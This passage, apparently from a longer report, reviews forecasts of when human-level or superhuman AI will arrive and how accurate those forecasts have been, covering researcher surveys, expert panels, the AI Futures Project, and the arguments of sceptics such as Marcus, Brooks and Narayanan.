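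This is weaker evidence against AI's abilities than it looks, because a useful technology can take a long time to affect productivity across the economy. Suppose that AI doubles the speed of 5% of all work. The hours needed to produce the same output fall by 2.5%, so output per hour rises by about 2.6%. If businesses take three years to make the change, AI raises output per hour by less than 1% a year, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that changes productivity.

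Slow adoption is therefore probably part of the explanation. Factories took about four decades to get most of the benefit from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. A company that uses AI today has to decide who checks the output and who is responsible for mistakes. But AI's weakness at messy work matters too. If an AI writes a report in ten minutes and an employee then spends a day correcting it, the company may gain nothing.

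Some of the gap also comes from the difficulty of measuring productivity, even inside AI companies. Engineers at Anthropic were producing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. National statistics understate gains because they value work by what people pay for it, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to them.

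## What have forecasters predicted, and how accurate were they?

Asking the people who work on AI is an older way to forecast it than extending a trend in test results. In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American colleagues how long it would take computers to match the intelligence of an adult human. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about 17% chose 20 years, 19% chose 50 years and 25% chose more than 50. Those who chose more than 50 years were right, because no such machine existed by 2022.

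### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom contacted 549 people, including conference participants, members of a Greek AI association and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Only 170 replied. The median answers were 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance, though the 29 highly cited authors who replied gave 2050 for a 50% chance.

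AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run four larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did. Unaided machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines count once they are feasible, even if nobody uses them.

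| Survey | Respondents | Even odds by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 | 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The date by which surveyed AI researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. In 2023 the researchers also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

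The 2047 date for even odds comes from an average of individual forecasts. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. The typical researcher doesn't necessarily expect HLMI in that year. If one person were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2040 and another were certain that it never would, their average for 2040 would be 50%, though neither of them would give that probability.

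The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until 2026. Its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" in the rest of its title.

A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed out that only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded, and suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey. If those researchers also expect slower progress, the true median for the field would be later than 2047.

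### How the question changes the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers about human-level AI in two ways. It asked some when machines could do every task, and others when machines could do every occupation. The forecast date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

The two dates should be close together because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, which also appeared in 2016 and 2022, but they suggest several explanations. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have considered physical work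 when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or estimated when employers would replace people rather than when they could. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

Researchers' forecasts also depend on whether they are asked for a year or a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20. When it asked other researchers for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only when the question was about 40 years.

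Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, which gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. News reports mostly gave the date from the question about tasks, which was earlier. The researchers disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

The 2047 date is therefore an unreliable guide to what AI researchers expect. The change between surveys is better evidence, because AI Impacts kept the wording the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier.

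### Is it always 25 years away?

The common joke that human-level AI is always a couple of decades off has some truth in it. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions going back to the 1950s and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. A date in that range is close enough to excite people, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

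The surveys only partly fit this pattern. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, 41% of the 123 people who answered said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. The researchers surveyed in 2016 put HLMI 45 years ahead.

Between 2016 and 2023, the expected date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 24. If forecasters had kept HLMI the same distance away, the date would have moved seven years later. But 24 years is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found so common, so the latest forecast could still reflect a habit of placing AI about that far away.

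Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted when human-level AI would arrive by comparing the growing power of computers with estimates of how much computation the brain does. Moravec, a roboticist, predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Moravec's first date was wrong, but Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts, made about 25 years ahead, could still prove right.

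### A panel of experts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the institute asked them when AGI would arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition. AGI must be a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

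- In every occupation that is mostly non-physical, it can outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with people's performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as paying people to do the same work.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. On the assumption that it would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, and their median date was 2047.

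The assumption makes these dates earlier. The overall chance of AGI by a given year is the chance under that assumption multiplied by 80%.

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the date in the headline. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

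The experts were also predicting a vote, because the institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. This gives the question a way to be settled, but could make the date later if panellists are slow to agree. The institute had trouble with a similar question in an earlier survey, where it first reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. After criticism, it changed this to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match, according to a note added to the forum post *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. These claims differ because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario might still think it has no chance of being correct.

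The panel has revised its views slowly. In 2025 and 2026, members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Forecasts for the next two years

The AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI much sooner. This small research group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. At the time, the group's forecasting model predicted that AI able to do all of a company's coding would arrive in 2027 or 2028. In December 2025 the group released a new model, which predicted 2032. The group said most of the change came from better modelling, not new evidence about AI. In particular, it had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research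 before AI could do all the coding.

Eleven months later the forecasts moved the other way, toward earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. A company with this AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers than replace the AI with the best human researchers in the world. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave even odds that such an AI would arrive before 2029. By November the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

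Their main reason was METR's report that AI had sharply sped up progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI itself now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. The group's view of how much AI speeds up AI research had thus led it to push its dates back in 2025 and bring them forward in 2026.

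The group used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in Anthropic's use of AI for research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Run the full model and keep only the results that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

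The dates agree well, but most of the methods depend on data from one company. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, several of these dates are too early.

Other forecasters changed their minds in the same month. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a group that watches for signs of global catastrophe, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, predicted very rapid progress very soon and said that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz describes many of these changes as responses to METR's report, so those are not independent evidence.

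### Why the dates are decades apart

Differences in definition explain little of this disagreement, though they explain many others about AI forecasts. The expert panel's AGI has to beat a professional in the top tenth of an occupation. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that an AI able to beat the very best people will arrive before 2028, even though that is harder to build than the panel's AGI. AI Impacts' HLMI must also do physical work, yet its date of 2047 is slightly earlier than the panel's. The panel's conditions on cost and commercial availability could delay its AGI by a few years, but probably not by twenty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion about the field as a whole. Even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often expect very different dates.

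The timing of the surveys explains some of the gap. The panel answered in the spring, before AI had solved any Millennium Prize Problems and before METR had reported on Anthropic. Its members might give earlier dates today.

A larger part of the gap comes from what forecasters assume about AI speeding up its own development. Suppose reaching some level of AI would take another 12 years at the pace of progress before AI began to help, or 24 years if the task is twice as large. The table shows how long it would take under three assumptions about the speedup.

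| Pace of progress | 12 years of work left | 24 years of work left |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before AI helped | 12 years | 24 years |
| 1.7 times as fast, and constant | 7 years | 14 years |
| 1.7 times as fast now, and doubling every year | 2.6 years | 3.4 years |

In the last row, doubling the amount of work adds less than a year. Someone who expects the speedup to keep growing will therefore predict an early date almost regardless of how much work is left. Someone who expects it to level off, perhaps because good ideas become harder to find or companies run short of computing power for experiments, could accept METR's figures and still expect to wait many years. In the AI Futures Project's simulations from December 2025, full automation of AI research sometimes leads to superintelligence within months, and sometimes the speedup fades until companies get more computing power.

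Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of reaching the human level. The median answer was 90% among people who had attended conferences on AGI but 50% among the most cited authors. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

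People who expect superhuman AI soon are more likely to join an AI company or a group that forecasts AI, so it isn't surprising that these groups predict early dates. Staff at AI companies also have a financial interest in high expectations. But they see unreleased models and internal data, so their forecasts could be biased and still be better informed than outsiders' forecasts.

### Forecasts that were too slow

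In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

Forecasts about research mathematics were further off. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher thought AI wouldn't solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits that he gave such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, although he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030.

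Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the expert panel's forecasts of whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave it an 81% chance, and the least optimistic quarter gave it 30%. Both forecasts allowed for success, so neither was strictly wrong, but the more optimistic group should get much more credit.

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The table combines some of his examples with the expert panel's forecast of METR's time horizon.

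| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success (median expert) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

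Todd gives two main reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but the score has doubled, and another doubling or two can soon make it large.

Leaders of AI companies were the main group who erred in the other direction, expecting progress slightly too soon. Todd calculates that things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. He also says that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts. But it underestimated revenue. Its forecast for the leading AI company was $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion.

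### Forecasts that were too fast

Many forecasts in the history of AI have also been far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would be better than them at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. Software now reads many kinds of scan well, but American hospitals offered a record number of training places for radiologists in 2025. Radiologists also talk to doctors and patients and carry out procedures, and hospitals need someone to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

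Car makers have repeatedly promised self-driving cars sooner than they could deliver them. In 2016 Ford announced it would have cars without steering wheels on the road by 2021, but it gave up on the project in 2022. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis the following year. Tesla started its first small service in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. Other companies now carry passengers without a driver, but only in some cities.

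*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) is a website that scores well-known predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and judged four of them wrong. All four predicted faster progress than occurred, including Hinton's and a prediction by Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth was about the gold medal in mathematics. Five is a very small sample, and the site deliberately picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme.

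Forecasters have made large mistakes in both directions. Recent forecasts that underestimated AI progress were mostly about tests and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Forecasts that overestimated it were mostly about whole jobs, physical work, or machines doing everything that people do. AI companies' revenue is the clearest exception to this pattern, because it depends on customers but still grew faster than most people expected. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total employment or economic output by now.

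Superhuman AI would have to do well at both kinds of task. Simon's forecast is a warning to anyone who expects it soon, because he too had seen computers succeed at reasoning that people found hard. But today's forecasters have much more evidence than he did. In 1965 no program could hold a conversation or do an hour of ordinary office work.

### What short-range accuracy can tell us

In the last weeks of 2024 and the first weeks of 2025, 421 people predicted how far AI would get by the end of 2025. They were mostly readers of the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Many also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the right answer. Epoch AI later reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

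| Question | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

About 80% of the ranges should contain the result if forecasters know how uncertain they are. The share was close to 80% for most of the benchmarks, but the forecasters were overconfident about revenue. OpenAI also raised its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The rating went from "medium" to "high", but the forecasters had given this only a 30% chance.

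Epoch AI then compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmarks, the average score was −0.014 for the first group and +0.059 for the second, where higher is better. This gap is weak evidence of a real difference, because chance alone would produce one at least this large 39% of the time if the groups were equally good at forecasting.

Test scores from 2025 don't show which group understood AI better, because people can predict the same scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. One important disagreement between them is how far high benchmark scores bring AI towards doing real jobs, which another year of high scores would not settle.

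A forecaster who underestimated progress over the last two years should still consider making their longer-term predictions earlier. How much earlier depends on why they chose those dates. Suppose someone in 2026 expects superhuman AI in 2050 based only on an assumed rate of progress, and progress turns out to be twice as fast. The wait falls from 24 years to 12, and the date moves to 2038. But if they chose 2050 because robots are clumsy or because AI can't learn a job over several months, faster progress in mathematics gives them little reason to change it.

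Long-range forecasts are hard to check directly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that few forecasts in the field have been settled, which makes it hard to learn whose methods work. Forecasters who do well on one-year questions might not do well on a question about 2050.

The forecasts from November 2026 are unusual because their dates are so close. The AI Futures Project gives a 50% chance, the middle of its range, that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, while its more cautious critics give 2%. If you start out thinking the two sides are equally likely to be right, the odds will move to 25 to 1 in favour of the AI Futures Project if this happens, but only to about 2 to 1 against it if it doesn't, because the group also gave that outcome a 50% chance. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI development in 2027, the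 forecast will go untested, since the group assumed that they wouldn't.

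## How have the sceptics' views changed, and what do they argue now?

About every five years, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field. Its three reports so far record mainstream caution about AI at different dates. In the first, *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and thought it unlikely that anyone would soon build a machine with long-term goals of its own.

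Some researchers found the panel too confident. In a news story reposted by gotcha!, the physicist Max Tegmark objected to what he described as the panel's claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agreed that AI was no imminent threat but asked whether the outlook was too rosy.

Grosz and Stone, two of the project's leaders, wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". They argued that every application took years of research and its own careful construction, and that driving a car and folding laundry needed very different algorithms. This turned out to be wrong for work on a computer, since one language model can now write software, translate and answer medical questions. It was more accurate for laundry, which most robots still can't fold.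 The panel had also been too optimistic about self-driving transport, which it projected might "soon be commonplace".

The second panel reported in September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT was released. In AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, it judged AI "very far from human abilities" in common sense, in which it included understanding causes and drawing analogies. It thought AI might never gain general intelligence without closer contact with the physical world. But it called the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, a promising tool for making AI more general. According to Stanford HAI's *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the panel did not foresee superintelligent machines taking over and worried more about faked videos and biased decisions.

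The third report came out on 10 November 2026. Its panel found no consensus on how to define AGI and said it was impossible to predict whether progress would continue or flatten. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists among the report's main conclusions that few people predicted where AI would be today and that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are now emerging. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, notes that the panel also found that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that AI "is not yet paying its way".

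AI100 used to predict that general AI was far off, and now declines to make a prediction. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the notice for a talk by the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, said he would discuss why insiders in the field had underestimated how far the transformer would go. The reports can't show who changed their mind, though, because the panels had different members. Only one person, the roboticist Julie Shah, sat on both of the first two.

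### Critics who changed their minds

Some critics have changed their views on when superhuman AI might arrive, how to define it or how dangerous it would be, but those who change one view don't always change the others.

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about both when superhuman AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. Until early 2023 he thought AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away, or further. That May, after leaving Google, he cut this to between five and 20 years. Chatbots' abilities had led him to think that artificial networks might learn better than brains do, partly because many copies of a network can learn different things and share what they learn. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct within 30 years at 10–20%. In August 2025 he still considered five to 20 years a reasonable bet, which moved his expected dates about two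 years later than his 2023 estimate.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind even faster. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 had answered a question about the world record for walking across the English Channel as if there were one, and called the model clueless. By July 2023 he was telling an interviewer that his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI would soon eclipse people. Newer chatbots were doing things he had thought impossible for such simple networks. He also found it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity.

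In August 2025 François Chollet said his estimate of the time to AGI had fallen from ten years to five, because models could now adapt to a new problem while working on it. In June 2024 he had called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI and said OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years. That December OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on his ARC puzzles, which he had designed to resist memorisation, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. His shorter estimate doesn't contradict his 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion, which was about what would happen after human-level AI arrived.

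In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives Andrej Karpathy as his main example of a changed view. Karpathy is a programmer and a founding member of OpenAI. In October 2025 he called AI agents "slop" and said it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin calls this a complete reversal. Karpathy did reverse his view of AI for programming, but his second remark gave no new date for AGI.

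Wiblin has withdrawn an argument he made in January 2026, that models were improving largely by thinking for longer and that AI labour might soon cost more than human labour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later analysed METR's tasks and found that AI's costs had stayed at around 3% of a person's, even as the tasks got longer. Wiblin concedes that costs probably won't limit AI much in the next few years, though he notes that this is one analysis of one benchmark.

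Yann LeCun has changed some of his views, but not his view of AI's danger. In December 2023 he thought AI was decades away from human-like common sense. A year later he said human-level AI might take five to ten years if everything went well, but would probably take longer. He has also replaced AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence.

### Critics who kept their position

Rodney Brooks, who co-wrote the 2016 report, published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every January since. He predicted that a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would not appear before 2048, and that a robot that understood people as a six-year-old does would not appear in his lifetime. He also expected the next big thing after deep learning to arrive between 2023 and 2027, and later accepted that chatbots fitted that description. His reason for doubt hasn't changed.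 He thinks that when people see a machine do one impressive thing, they assume it has all the other abilities of a person who can do it.

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus argued that larger neural networks would not become reliable without symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules as ordinary software does. He still doubts that AGI is near. A comment on Schubert's *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) quotes Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis as calling it "misguided" to predict future AI from METR's graph of time horizons. Marcus was partly right. The 2026 AI100 panel thinks that simply adding data and computing power is reaching its limits, and today's models rely on symbolic tools such as code interpreters and proof checkers. But progress didn't stop, and readers who took his title to mean it would were badly misled.

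Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, helped write the 2021 AI100 report. In a paper that April she listed four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts, including the belief that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Her main objection is still that a test score doesn't show which ability produced it, and she has tested newer models with this in mind. In 2025 she and her colleagues gave o3 simple grid-pattern puzzles and asked it to state the rule it had used. When the grids were written as text, o3 matched people's accuracy, but its rules often relied on surface features that people ignored.

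Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith still hold, as they did in 2022, that machines cannot match human intelligence. Of these critics, only they deny that superhuman AI is possible.

### Have sceptics moved the goalposts?

Believers in superhuman AI often accuse critics of moving the goalposts. When a machine does something a critic said machines couldn't do, the critic decides that it never required intelligence. Some good evidence supports this charge. In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. In January 2022 LeCun said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

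The 2021 AI100 panel also named inspiring open challenges, and AIhub's *One hundred year study on artificial intelligence AI100 2021 report released* (2021) lists four of them.

| Challenge | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Turing test | In a 2025 experiment with five-minute chats, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time |
| International Math Olympiad | AI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025 |
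| The AI scientist | AI has solved famous mathematical problems, but doesn't yet run whole research programmes reliably |
| RoboCup (robots that can beat the best human football team) | Robots are nowhere near |

AI has met two of these challenges, at least in some form, and part of a third within five years. Few critics now treat the first two as proof of general intelligence.

Critics reply that the old tests were poor measures, and some were. Deep Blue won at chess by examining about 200 million positions a second, a method that was no help with other tasks such as writing poetry. Other tests contain mistakes, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives error rates of up to 42% for widely used benchmarks. Exams designed for people can also mislead when given to AI, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn about IQ tests.

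This reply is convincing when the critic can explain how the machine passed the test without the ability it was meant to measure, as with Deep Blue. It is less convincing for the Olympiad, where general language models wrote proofs in ordinary English for problems they had not seen before. A critic who drops a test should also say in advance which new test, if passed, would change their mind.

Some have done so. In May 2022 Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would fail at least three of five tests in 2029:

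- understand a film well enough to answer questions about it
- do the same for a novel
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check

AI has since produced a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, so it may already have passed the last test, and if not, the test looks within reach. No robot is close to passing the kitchen test. Chollet has a more open-ended standard. He says AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Such tasks are getting harder to find, but he has released new puzzles each time models mastered the old ones. This follows from the standard he announced, though it looks like moving the goalposts.

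Critics can fairly change a definition if they admit what it replaces, but not if they use the new definition to claim that their old forecast was right. One commenter on Schubert's essay said that sceptics had mostly changed their views in response to the evidence, "or at least claimed that they never actually believed in long timelines". People who expect AGI soon can cheat in the opposite way, by loosening the definition until an existing system meets it.

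### Extraordinary claims

Sceptics now rely much less on claims about what AI cannot do. Williams, a sceptic, starts from priors, meaning what one should expect before looking at the specific evidence. He argues that superintelligence within a few years, followed at once by the largest and fastest transformation in history, is an extraordinary claim, and that most such claims turn out to be false. He does not dismiss language models as fancy autocomplete or predict that deep learning is about to fail.

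That is a good reason to start with a low probability, but evidence can raise a low probability quickly. Suppose someone begins with a 2% chance that superintelligence will arrive within a few years. If the events of 2026 were ten times as likely in a world where it is coming as in one where it isn't, the chance rises to about 17%. If they were 50 times as likely, it rises to about 51%. The disagreement is then about how much more likely those events are if superintelligence is coming. Williams himself cites some evidence that is awkward for his view, including a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI's progress up to 2026, which has held up well.

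### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. They distinguish three stages: progress in AI methods, the development of useful products from those methods, and adoption by people and organisations. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Before a hospital adopts a diagnostic tool that scores well on a benchmark, someone has to show that it is safe with real patients and train the staff to use it. Where errors are dangerous, developers also have to learn from real use, which they can expand only gradually.

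People who expect faster change point to AI companies' revenue. Wiblin reports that over six months the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annual rate of 700%, from a base of tens of billions of dollars. Software also spreads faster than electric motors did, because nobody has to rebuild a factory to use it.

But AI companies can use their own models for research on the day they finish training them. If AI can speed up AI research, slow adoption by hospitals won't prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger against a rapid transformation of the economy than against the rapid development of superhuman AI.

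### Thinking and waiting

Kelly's fifth claim is that intelligence is only one factor in progress. On his blog he mocks the opposite view as "thinkism", the belief that enough brainpower can solve any problem. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider to test their ideas.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a research project takes ten years, of which people spend four thinking and six waiting for experiments.

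| Change | Length of the project |
|---|---|
| None | 10 years |
| Thinking is ten times as fast | 6.4 years |
| Thinking takes no time | 6 years |
| Thinking takes no time, and better planning halves the experiments needed | 3 years |
| As above, with two experiments running at a time | 1.5 years |

The first three rows show Kelly's point, since infinitely fast thinking alone less than doubles the pace. The last two rows show the best reply, which is that clever people also choose their experiments better, so they need fewer of them, and find ways to run several at once.

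The Covid-19 vaccines are an example of both. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days in January 2020, then needed 11 months to test it and get it authorised. Cleverer designers couldn't have cut those 11 months to two days. But vaccines had usually taken years, and much of the time saved came from overlapping trial stages and starting to manufacture before the results were in.

Kelly's claim is a strong argument for limits on AI in medicine and particle physics, but it has little force in mathematics, which needs no laboratory, or in hacking, where an attacker can often test an idea in seconds.

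### Fields where data are slow to gather

Tadepalli identifies a similar gap in the argument for superintelligence in 2027. In the AI Futures Project's model, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is one more problem for AI research to solve. People who expect a long wait usually dispute that step. They argue that even a very good AI researcher would need data from other fields, and that in many of those fields data take a long time to gather. Researchers can see the effect of a change to a training method within hours, but a company may need years to find out whether its strategy was right.

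METR's report on Anthropic covers only AI research. Tadepalli says the report should not change the minds of those who already believed that progress would stall before reaching superintelligence. He finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

One reply is that people learn these jobs from very little data. A good negotiator may have taken part in a few hundred deals, and a chief executive may have made only a few dozen big decisions. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person wouldn't need more. Making machines learn from fewer examples is a problem in AI research, so a superhuman AI researcher might solve it. But nobody has shown that it would, and even an efficient learner would have to wait for the outcomes of its own decisions.

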